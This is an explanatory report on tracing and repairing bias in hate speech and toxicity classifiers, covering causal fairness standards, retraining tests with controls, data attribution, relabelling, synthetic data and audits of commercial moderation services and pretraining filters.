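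The text causes the label when readers judge whether a review is helpful. If an outside factor influences both topic and label, an invariant model then gives every topic the same distribution of scores, so a moderation model would flag the same share of posts about each group. The label causes the text when a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. In moderation, an invariant model of this kind gives every topic the same distribution of scores among harmful posts, and likewise among harmless posts, so false positive and false negative rates are each equal across topics.

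These two standards conflict when base rates differ. In the earlier example, the model that did not use the topic had equal error rates for both sets of posts, but it flagged 15.7% of the posts about the group and only 3.5% of the others. The example assumed that harm determines the wording, so equal error rates are the appropriate standard. Equal flag rates would have required missing more attacks on the group or deleting more harmless posts about other subjects.

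In moderation, causation can run from text to label or from label to text. A rater reads the post and then chooses a label, but an author may decide to insult someone and then write the words. Eisenstein calls the direction of causation a vexed question for this reason. If selection skew is the only source of the association between topic and label, and the topic is otherwise irrelevant, equal error rates are the right standard whichever way causation runs.

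Choosing the wrong penalty can do harm. In one experiment on Amazon reviews, the label caused the text, and a penalty designed for the opposite direction made the model more sensitive to changes that should not have mattered. The theory also assumes fairly simple causal structures, and the researchers leave it to the model's users to decide which associations are spurious.

### Later attempts to settle the question

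Some later work tries to replace part of this judgement with a measurement. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, offer a test for associations that belong to a single dataset:

relative spuriousness = effect of the feature on a model trained on one dataset − its average effect on models trained on each of nine datasets

A feature's effect is how much the probability of "hateful" falls when the feature is removed from a hateful post. Suppose removing the phrase "Trump is" lowers the probability by 0.50 in one model but by 0.05 on average across models. The relative spuriousness is the difference, 0.45, so that model probably relies on the phrase because of the dataset it was trained on.

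The method cannot detect a skew that all nine datasets share. Zhang and colleagues found that identity words predicted hate in almost all of them, while sentence patterns were more specific to individual datasets. They handled identity words separately by listing the words most correlated with hate and checking the list by hand.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates more of the process. A language model proposes patterns and writes each as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove each pattern without changing the meaning, and the system checks whether the classifier's score drops. On a large set of news comments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the surviving patterns to rebalance the training of the classifier's last layer. Accuracy for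 the group it classified least accurately was 70.1%, the same as with a method that needs people to label the identities mentioned.

This is good evidence that a team can find and reduce such associations without demographic labels, but it does not remove the need for judgement. Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation as any attribute that changes the probability of a label, which would include ordinary insults in a toxicity dataset. To narrow the search, they instruct the language model to propose only patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. The model's output therefore replaces an expert's decision about relevance, and someone still has to check it.

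Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, explain why statistics alone are unlikely to settle whether an association is distorted or real. They analysed 65 papers and found that very few used a formal causal definition of spurious correlation. Researchers called a correlation spurious for one of four reasons: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not use it, or it was socially harmful.

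A word's association with hate can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. In Kennedy and colleagues' random sample of Gab posts, "muslim" was a useful sign of hate, and it would probably remain one in new Gab posts, but it failed on New York Times articles. A human moderator on Gab might well read a post more carefully after seeing the word, but would not remove the post because of it. If a platform's model removed posts for containing the word, Muslims would lose harmless posts about their own lives. An engineer who calls the association spurious should therefore say in which sense, because new training data from the site being moderated would fix the failure on news articles but might leave the harm on Gab unchanged.

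## Changing the data to test the diagnosis

An engineer who blames skewed training data for an error can change the suspected data, retrain the model and see whether the error goes away. This retraining test is stronger evidence than a word count or an influence score because it measures the effect of the change directly. A word count shows which words stand out in the training data, but the model may not rely on them. An influence score predicts the effect of a change to the data, using approximations that often fail in large networks. Jiao and colleagues used a retraining test to check their rankings. They removed the 30 training examples ranked as most responsible for unsafe answers, and the retrained model was safer.

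### What a sound test needs

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, so a single comparison of before and after can mislead. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes a model's output on a test post as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

Here S is the training set and ξ is the chance events of one run, such as the order of the examples. F is the average output over many runs, and ε is the difference between this run's output and that average. A repair works if it changes F, but if an engineer trains only once before the repair and once after, the difference between the two outputs also includes the ε from each run.

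Chance can affect the errors on particular groups much more than it affects overall accuracy. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) describes a toxicity classifier whose accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 when only the random seed changed, while a measure of how far its error rates differed between religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A team could report a large improvement by picking a lucky seed, without changing the data.

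The remedy is to train each version several times and compare the averages. If a false positive rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and the team trains each version k times, then:

typical error of the comparison = s × √(2 ÷ k)

If s, the standard deviation between training runs, is 4 percentage points, comparing one run of each version gives a typical error of 5.7 points. Ten runs of each reduce it to 1.8. A larger test set can't replace the extra runs, because all the test posts share the same training run and a lucky run can shift many of their results together. A single post is also not enough to judge a repair. *CoPE* cites research in which classifiers of similar accuracy disagreed about the same content because of small choices such as the random seed.

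A sound test also needs a control that changes the same amount of other data, like the random additions in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. If the repair takes 1,000 tweets in a dialect that were labeled toxic and relabels them as harmless, the control should do the same to 1,000 randomly chosen tweets labeled toxic in that dialect. Otherwise the improvement might come from having fewer toxic labels, no matter which ones were changed.

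Some of the test posts should come from a different source than the training posts and be labeled by different people. If the test posts have the same skew, a model that has stopped making the error may score worse than one that still makes it.

### When a repair works for the wrong reason

Even a well-run test can point to the wrong source. Suppose a language model's pretraining adds 2 to the log-odds that "I am a gay man" is toxic, while the platform's own training data are balanced and add nothing. The score is then 0.88. The engineer adds harmless comments containing "gay", which contribute −3, and the score drops to 0.27. The false positive has gone, although the platform's data never caused it. (Real networks do not add up influences this neatly.)

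Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that image models inherited biases from pretraining, but that fairly minor changes to the later training data could correct them, often with little loss of accuracy. For language models, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes bias in the finished model mainly to the later training data and finds that this training can partly overwrite the effects of pretraining. The platform's own data is therefore a reasonable place to look first, but these findings don't establish that it caused the errors.

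To separate the two sources, an engineer can fine-tune several different pretrained models on the platform's unrepaired data. An error that appears in all of them probably comes from that data, or from something that all the pretraining texts share. An error that appears in only one points to that model's pretraining. Random variation in pretraining can also make models differ. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes a study of 25 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. Their fairness results varied so much that the researchers questioned the value of common methods for reducing bias.

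### Removing the examples behind the worst errors

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, turned data attribution into a repair. They used TRAK to estimate how much each training example helped or hurt the model on each group, then combined the estimates:

score of example i = Σ over groups g of w_g × (average effect of i on group g)

The weight w_g is larger for groups on which the model does badly, so a negative score marks an example that mainly hurts the worst-served groups. The team removed every example with a negative score and retrained. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group:

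| Task | Ordinary training | Random removal until groups are equal | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old face | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Blond or not | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Land bird or water bird | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Relation between two sentences | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

Equalising the groups requires a group label for every training example, but targeted removal requires labels only for a small validation set. In the face task, the training set had 40,000 images of young women and old men and 10,000 of old women and young men. Equalising the groups meant discarding 30,000 images, while targeted removal needed to discard only about 10,000. Removing images at random was less effective than targeted removal.

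Jain and colleagues also found clues to the cause in the discarded images. The categories with the worst scores had many labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. Leaving out five whole categories, including young people with grey hair, raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56.7% to 68.4%. A description like "young people with grey hair" is more useful to an investigator than a list of 10,000 images, because the investigator can check how raters labelled that category.

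None of these tasks is moderation, and in the face task the researchers had created the imbalance themselves. The method also removes training examples that hurt performance on the worst-served group, whether or not the examples are faulty. In a moderation dataset, these could include correctly labelled insults containing "gay". Removing them would reduce false positives, but the model might miss more insults, so a team would have to check both error rates.

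### Filtering and relabelling tweets

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, 2020) came close to a full retraining test on moderation data. Zhou used 86,000 of the tweets that Founta and colleagues had collected, trained each classifier three times, included a random control and tested the classifiers on tweets from another source.

Several of the repairs kept only a third of the training tweets. One, AFLite, discarded tweets that very simple classifiers could label correctly, on the theory that such tweets contain giveaway words. Another, DataMaps, recorded the classifier's confidence in each label during training and sorted the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones. Here are the results for ordinary identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim":

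| Training tweets | Correlation between identity terms and the toxic label | False positive rate on tweets with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.045 | 10.2% |
| Random third | 0.035 | 9.3% |
| AFLite third | 0.043 | 11.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 0.013 | 7.4% |
| Hard third | 0.008 | 6.3% |
| Easy third | 0.077 | 5.9% |

The random third did about as well as the full set, so the improvement from the hard tweets came from which tweets were kept. Surprisingly, the easy tweets produced the lowest false positive rate, even though they had the strongest link between identity terms and toxicity. A ranking of the datasets by word counts would have put the easy tweets last. The classifier trained on them was not better overall, though, because it also missed more of the toxic tweets that contained identity terms.

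For dialect, Zhou added a test on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the last three columns show how often each classifier flagged each group's tweets, not how often it was wrong.

| Training tweets | False positive rate on African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Gap in points |
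|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| AFLite third | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 |
| All, some relabelled | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Training on the hard tweets barely changed the gap between white and African American authors on tweets from outside the original dataset, although it had seemed to reduce dialect bias well within that dataset. Training on a random third of the tweets did slightly better on the outside tweets.

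Relabelling worked best on both tests. Zhou had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite toxic tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, Zhou relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect. Three researchers read 50 of the relabelled tweets and agreed with 84% of the new labels on average.

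This result supports the view that unfair labels caused part of the dialect bias, but the test lacks its most important control, which would be to relabel an arbitrary 954 toxic tweets in the dialect as harmless. That would probably also have made the classifier flag the dialect less. The rewriting sometimes changed more than dialect, as when "Retweet if you fuck with this" became "Retweet if you like this", so some of the effect may come from teaching the classifier to tolerate swearing. Zhou warns against using the method on a real platform, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English, and recommends asking speakers of the dialect to label the tweets.

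### A small set of trusted labels

Relabelling everything is expensive, so a platform may be able to afford careful labels for only a small share of its posts. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) tested how much a small set of careful labels can help. They kept the human labels on 46,232 news comments and used neural networks that imperfectly imitated the human raters to label another 878,620. The networks' labels were more biased with respect to identity groups than the human labels.

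The team trained BERT classifiers in several ways, five times each. Training on all the comments and then continuing on only those with trusted labels gave the highest AUC, 94.9%. Using only the trusted labels, or mixing both kinds without distinction, gave about 94.2%.

The team measured bias by comparing harmless comments that mentioned a group with harmless comments that did not, and recording how often the first kind scored as more toxic. An unbiased classifier would score 50%. Averaged over 13 groups, every approach scored between 67.7% and 68.2%. Using only the trusted labels gave the least bias, but the difference was tiny.

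This gap remained without the biased labels, so an engineer who had blamed them for it would have to reconsider. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels may contain a milder form of the same bias. Pretraining or the mix of comments could also be responsible. Some of the gap may not be an error, since harmless comments about religion or race may be closer to breaking the rules than harmless comments about parking.

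Other measures of bias did improve with the most accurate approach, but they also improve whenever a classifier gets better in general. The approaches might also rank differently with labels from human raters, because the biased labels in this test were artificial. When the team made those labels somewhat more accurate, the advantage of finishing training on trusted labels over simple mixing shrank from 0.6 points of AUC to 0.1.

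### Deleting or replacing protected words

If a few words cause the errors, a team can edit them out of the training posts, as Ramponi and Tonelli did when they masked identity terms. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice of words. It finds the 400 words that most strongly push a classifier towards "toxic", then uses a language model to pick out those that refer to protected characteristics such as race, religion or disability. For a public toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, it found 93 such words, of which a fixed list from earlier research would have caught only 9.

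The team then tried five changes to the 159,571 training comments and retrained the classifier after each:

| Change to the training comments | Protected words in the new top 400 | Of these, already in the old top 400 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 93 | 0.815 |
| Remove sentences with the words | 37 | 16 | 0.816 |
| Remove the words only | 40 | 21 | 0.828 |
| Replace each with a similar word | 56 | 36 | 0.812 |
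| Add copies with five similar words | 80 | 50 | 0.783 |
| Replace each with a broader term | 51 | 32 | 0.812 |

Removal worked better than replacement, possibly because replacement brings in new protected words. For example, the word most similar to "gay" may well be "lesbian". But even after whole sentences were removed, 21 protected words that had not been in the top 400 entered it, as part of the classifier's reliance moved to other words for the same groups.

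Greco and colleagues also applied the classifiers to 439,163 employee reviews of companies, a very different kind of text. In those reviews, the number of protected words in the top 400 dropped from 76 to 16 with sentence removal and to 19 with word removal.

This is a weaker test of cause than Zhou's. The main measure counts influential words, not wrongly flagged posts, although the team also saw fewer false positives after removal. The team had no random control and compared the results with the published classifier rather than a fresh one trained on the unchanged comments, so some of the difference could come from the new training run. The system also ignores context, so it treats the "black" in "a new black desk" as a reference to race.

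### Adding synthetic posts

When the suspected fault is a shortage of posts about some group, the natural test is to add more, and language models can write them cheaply. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, started with 1,000 real posts and added up to 30,000 synthetic ones. They compared text from several language models with two much simpler methods: repeating the real posts, and making altered copies by swapping, inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. They ran each version five times. The table shows F1 on hateful posts for five of the seven target groups, with one of the better language model versions:

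| Target of the post | 1,000 real posts | Real posts repeated | Random word edits | Posts written by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Origin | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Religion | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Disability | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Age | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Repetition adds no new information, yet it produced most of the gain for origin and religion. For religious hate, much of the problem was that the classifier had not trained long enough on the examples it had. Without this control, a team might have concluded that it lacked examples. For age, the generated posts helped but repetition hardly did, which fits a real shortage better. This evidence is weak, though, because the scores for age varied a lot between runs.

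Random word edits beat every language model for every group except age. Telling the language models which group to write about made their posts more realistic in most cases, but did not reliably improve the classifiers. When T5's prompt contained three example posts and did not name a target group, the model wrote only nonsense in the sample that two annotators read. Adding posts generated with this prompt still raised the overall F1 on hateful posts from 0.65 to 0.70. T5 wrote far more realistic posts after further training on the real ones. An improvement after adding posts about a group therefore does not prove that the classifier had lacked their content.

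On HateCheck's hand-built sentences, random word edits raised F1 for attacks on Muslims from 0.15 to 0.55, and the Llama posts raised it to 0.42. Adding some other generated sets made the classifier worse than adding nothing. Casula and Tonelli did not report results on this test for repeated posts, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new text.

### The same post under contradictory policies

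The repairs so far are meant to balance a dataset in which each post has one label. *CoPE* gives the same post different labels under different policies. One policy might ban any negative generalisation about immigrants, while another bans only threats against them. A post saying that immigrants are lazy violates the first but not the second, so it goes into the training set twice, each time with the text of one policy and the label that policy gives it.

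If half the policies forbid a post, then:

P(violation | post) = 0.5

A model that ignores the policy can do no better than guess at that post's labels. To get them right, it has to read the rule, and a fixed association between immigrants and hate doesn't help.

The developers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas, such as hate speech and self-harm, plus four stricter or more lenient versions. In some areas they also made small changes to each version, such as dropping one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per area. To label the posts, they had a tool built on GPT-4 judge each one under two wordings of the same policy. People reviewed only the posts where the two results differed, and the developers revised the policy until the results nearly always matched.

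This saves a great deal of labour, but it has the same weakness as a panel of raters who share a bias. If the tool misreads a dialect phrase as an insult under both wordings, the results match and nobody looks at the post. The contradictions also remove a topic association only if the labels are balanced across topics. If posts about gay people violate 70% of the policies in the training set and other posts violate 40%, the topic still predicts the label, and the model can rely on it whenever a policy is hard to interpret.

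The finished model has 9 billion weights. On hate speech, under policies it had not seen in training, its F1 was 91%, compared with 87% for the much larger GPT-4o. The two tied at 84% on an outside hate speech dataset. The smaller model scored only 73% on harassment. The evaluation does not include a model trained on the same posts without the contradictions, so the method's effect is unknown.

It is also unknown whether the model treats groups more evenly. The developers say that they have not systematically audited it for fairness across demographic groups or cultures, and that any reduction in bias "remains an empirical question". They tested it only in English. An audit could start by running harmless sentences about many groups under both strict and lenient policies. If the model flags "I am a gay man" under a policy that bans only threats, it still associates the word "gay" with abuse.

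### When the repair fails

If the error remains after retraining, the way in which it remains helps to narrow down the rival causes:

| Result after retraining | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| Scores fall but stay above the threshold | The threshold, or a larger version of the same change |
| Scores fall below the threshold but removals continue | Human reviewers, user reports or software that matches copies |
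| Scores do not move, but the error disappears with a different pretrained model | Pretraining |
| Scores do not move, and careful readers of the rule would also remove the posts | The rule |
| The control helps as much as the repair | The amount of data or the training method |

If a change to the data does not fix the error, the change was inadequate, but the diagnosis may still be right. The model may rely on related words after one is deleted, and relabelling a thousand posts may not be enough if ten thousand have the same fault. The engineer can check by repeating the test with a quarter, half and all of the suspected examples changed. If the error shrinks steadily, the engineer has probably found the right data but not enough of it. If the error stays the same even when all of them are changed, those examples are unlikely to be the main cause.

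The test labels may also be wrong. Training on Zhou's relabelled tweets lowered F1 on the original test set from 92.3 to 91.6. But that test set still had the old labels, so some of the lost points may come from tweets that the new classifier judged correctly and the raters had not.

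## Tracing errors in models whose data cannot be inspected

Linking an error to particular training examples requires access to them. Companies that sell moderation services usually keep their training data private, as do the developers of most large language models, whose pretraining text would be very hard to search even if it were public. Outsiders can only submit posts and study the scores. They can establish this way that a model associates a word or topic with harm, but the scores only suggest where the association came from.

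Suppose three services give "I am a gay man" a score of 0.90 and "I am a straight man" a score of 0.10. The first learned from comments collected in heated arguments. The second learned from a random sample in which raters had treated the word "gay" as offensive. The third learned from balanced, well-labelled comments but kept an association from pretraining. If the three services score every post identically, no test of the scores can tell them apart, yet each needs a different repair. Training a student model to copy a closed service does not solve the problem, because the student's training examples are not the ones the service learned from.

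### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Jigsaw's Perspective. The researchers sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, so current versions may behave differently.

The test posts came from four public datasets. Civil Comments contains long news comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with mostly open hate. SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on veiled hate, and a language model wrote much of ToxiGen. Here are the error rates on two of the datasets:

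| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: false negatives | SBIC: false positives | SBIC: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1% of the harmless sentences but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences.

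To find out whether identity terms raised the scores, the researchers swapped 34 of them for a counterpart, such as "gay" for "straight" or "Muslim" for "Christian", and calculated:

difference = score with the counterpart − score with the identity term

A negative value means that the identity term made the sentence look more hateful. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than the corresponding terms for white people. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased overall.

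The team also calculated Shapley values for the words in wrongly classified posts from HateXplain and ToxiGen. These identity terms were among the five strongest contributors to false positives on at least one of the two datasets:

| Service | Identity terms behind false positives |
|---|---|
| Amazon | homosexuality, caucasian |
| Google | gay, christians, mormon, hindu |
| Microsoft | gay, arabic |
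| OpenAI | gay, jews, muslim, christians, chinese |
| Perspective | gay, queer, black |

The swaps are better evidence than these lists. Hartmann and colleagues calculated the Shapley values only for errors, so the lists do not show whether the same words matter as much in correct decisions.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives. They attributed 15% to 27% of these to a neutral mention of a group for every service except Perspective, for which the figure was 6%. They also judged that 2% to 13% of the false positives were actually hateful, so some of the errors were in the test labels rather than the services' decisions.

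### From the test results to a likely source

Hartmann and colleagues suspect that sentences containing words like "gay" are overwhelmingly labelled as hate in the services' training data. This is plausible given HateXplain, a public dataset in which 85% of the sentences containing the team's identity terms were labelled as hate, as were 97% of those containing terms for Muslims. But nobody outside the companies knows whether the services were trained on similar data, and the researchers acknowledge that their lack of access limited what they could find out about the causes.

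Differences in a model's performance across test sets can also hint at what it was trained on. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, so Perspective probably learned from similar comments. Amazon's service scored 0.97 on Civil Comments and 0.73 to 0.79 elsewhere, which might mean that Amazon trained on Jigsaw's public data too. A simpler explanation is that the Civil Comments posts may have been easier to classify, because they were longer and the team had kept only those on which all raters agreed.

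Google's results illustrate how an outside test can suggest the wrong cause. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless, and it also did very badly on sentences about disability. The researchers expected from its error rates that the swaps would reveal a strong bias against Muslims too. The swaps did not, and the researchers could not explain why.

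The way the researchers read the scores may be responsible for these errors. Google's service returns scores for subjects such as religion, health, finance and weapons as well as for insults and toxicity. For each dataset, the researchers selected the categories that seemed to fit best and used the highest score among them. If they included subjects, a harmless sentence about Jewish people would count as hateful for being about religion. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would then change little, because both words concern religion. This would also explain why "tax" and "weapon" were among the main contributors to Google's false positives. In that case, fixing the problem would require choosing different categories rather than retraining on different data.

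### Topic Association Analysis

Some wrongly flagged comments contain no suspicious word. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether 30,000 harmless news comments were toxic. It wrongly flagged 49% of the comments with an offensive term and 5.6% of those without one. Because few comments contained offensive terms, 70% of the false positives had none. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are."

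The researchers developed Topic Association Analysis to find out which subjects a model connects with such comments. They have since revised the paper, and the method now works like this:

1. Collect false positives. The team gave each model harmless comments of fewer than ten words, without offensive terms, and kept between 1,210 and 5,000 that the model had flagged.
2. Ask the same model who would most likely write each comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated debate on an online forum.
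3. Find the main topics in these scenarios. Software grouped their words into 17 topics, such as debate, politics and education. The researchers added eight more on race, gender and political parties.
4. Measure how much each topic grows between the comment and the scenario. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists indicates how close the texts are in meaning.
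5. Repeat the process with harmless comments that the model passed correctly, and compare.

For topic t, comment c and scenario s, the growth is:

g = similarity(t, s) − similarity(t, c)

The amplification index then counts how often the topic grew or shrank:

I(t) = share of comments with g above zero − share with g below zero

Finally, the contrast between wrong and correct decisions is:

ΔI(t) = I(t) for false positives − I(t) for comments passed correctly

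Suppose "debate" grows in 80% of the false positives and shrinks in 20%, so its index is 0.60. Among correctly passed comments, it grows in 65% and shrinks in 35%, so its index is 0.30. The contrast between the two indexes is 0.30, so the model adds the subject of debate more often when it wrongly flags a comment.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), GPT-4 Turbo (2023) and Llama-3.1 8B (2024). Debate, conspiracy and politics showed the strongest contrasts, while race showed little contrast. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged the fewest comments, but its false positives were the most strongly associated with topic.

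### Whether an imagined scenario explains the decision

The model writes its scenario in response to a separate prompt, so the associations in it may not have affected the model's earlier decision. Wang and colleagues accept this and treat the scenarios as a record of the model's behaviour rather than its reasons for the decision. They had first asked models directly why they flagged harmless comments, but the answers were vague, for example that a comment "likely comes from someone attempting to insult or belittle" another person.

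Flagged comments may also be more hostile than passed ones, even if human raters labelled both harmless. "Silence would suit you better" sounds like part of an argument, and a person asked to imagine its setting might well describe a debate. The contrast would then come from the comments themselves. This could also explain why GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest associations, if it flags only the most hostile of the harmless comments and these suggest more arguments. Comparing flagged and passed comments that raters found equally hostile would help separate the two explanations.

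The researchers did test directly whether a topic affects decisions. They took 5,000 harmless comments and added an opening such as "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:". The table shows the false positive rate with each opening:

| Topic and speaker in the opening | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
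| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The largest change was 1.16 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms but means that GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 107 of the comments instead of 49. The openings changed both the speaker and the topic, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, except that the Democrat and the Republican both discuss politics, so the difference between them must come from the speaker. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest associations in its scenarios but changed the least in percentage points, although it also started with the lowest rate.

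The experiment therefore shows that the stated setting of a comment can affect whether the model flags it. It is much weaker evidence that the model supplies a political setting of its own and then flags the comment because of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the associations could come from an uneven mix of topics in pretraining or from safety training that penalised some themes too heavily, but their method cannot distinguish between these causes.

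### Auditing the filters that select training text

Outsiders may be able to run the filter that helped select a model's training text, even if they can't read the text itself. Developers use these pretraining filters to remove unwanted text before training a language model. They also use guardrails, which are moderation models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters and three guardrails in June 2026, using sentences from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The other two were classifiers, one from the Dolma project and one called HateBERT. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge. Here is how often five of the systems flagged sentences that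 mentioned different groups:

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The slur list flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The results were most extreme for Central Americans, with Llama Guard flagging 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned them, compared with 6.5% for Western Europeans.

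These are flag rates, not false positive rates, because people read only a small fraction of the sentences. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so many of them may have come from pornographic sites. If so, the guardrails may have reacted to sexual content rather than nationality. Replacing "Mexican" with "French" in the same sentences would test this, but the audit did not do so.

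It is also unclear which sentences the rates cover. Stranisci and colleagues describe a set of sentences that were each flagged by at least one filter. If the rates covered that set, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. In any case, the rates are probably far higher than they would be on ordinary web text.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one from a training set. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.46.

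These figures do not mean that nine out of ten flags are wrong. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are more likely to be borderline. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it, whereas a guardrail classifies a prompt or answer as safe or unsafe. For example, the researchers report support for keeping an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. A guardrail with a rule against sexual services could reasonably flag the same text.

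### How a biased filter skews the next model

A filter causes selection skew if it removes harmless text about one group more readily than other harmless text. Suppose a web collection contains 1,000 friendly sentences with the word "gay", 100 open insults and 100 veiled ones. The filter reacts to the word itself, so it removes 40% of the friendly sentences. It also removes 90% of the open insults but only 20% of the veiled ones.

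| Sentences containing "gay" | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1,000 | 600 |
| Openly insulting | 100 | 10 |
| Veiled insults | 100 | 80 |

The hostile share has fallen from 17% to 13%, so the filter appears to have worked. But the next model has 400 fewer friendly sentences to learn from, and only 7.5 for each veiled insult, down from 10. If a platform later uses that model for moderation, the model may misjudge ordinary posts about gay people, even though the platform's own data did not contribute to the error.

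In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter pretraining text, including work at Google and DeepMind. Since Perspective wrongly flags African American English, reclaimed slurs and posts about LGBTQ+ people more often than other text, filtering with it removes more of these communities' writing.

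Another 61 papers used Perspective to evaluate language models, sometimes models whose training text Perspective had also filtered or labelled. In those cases, a model can score better for having learned Perspective's mistakes. The Dolma classifier was trained on Jigsaw's public data, so judgements by Jigsaw's raters can also affect a language model whose developer never used Perspective.

If a filter is open, an investigator can measure part of this skew by running it on a public collection such as Common Crawl and comparing how often "gay" appears in friendly and hostile sentences before and after filtering. This would measure how the filter changes the text, but not how much the change affects any particular model.

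### Perspective's silent updates and closure

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers users no direct help moving to another service. In 2021, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

Researchers had trouble with Perspective API long before its closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues recount how Pozzobon and others rescored a widely used set of prompts in 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while only 232 were newly counted as toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking, although the models' answers were the same.

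An unannounced update may remove an error, but only the company knows what changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the training data caused it. If "I am a gay man" stops getting a high score, Jigsaw may have added harmless comments, corrected labels, changed the model's design or rescaled the scores. Two researchers who test the same sentence a year apart can reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the version tested.

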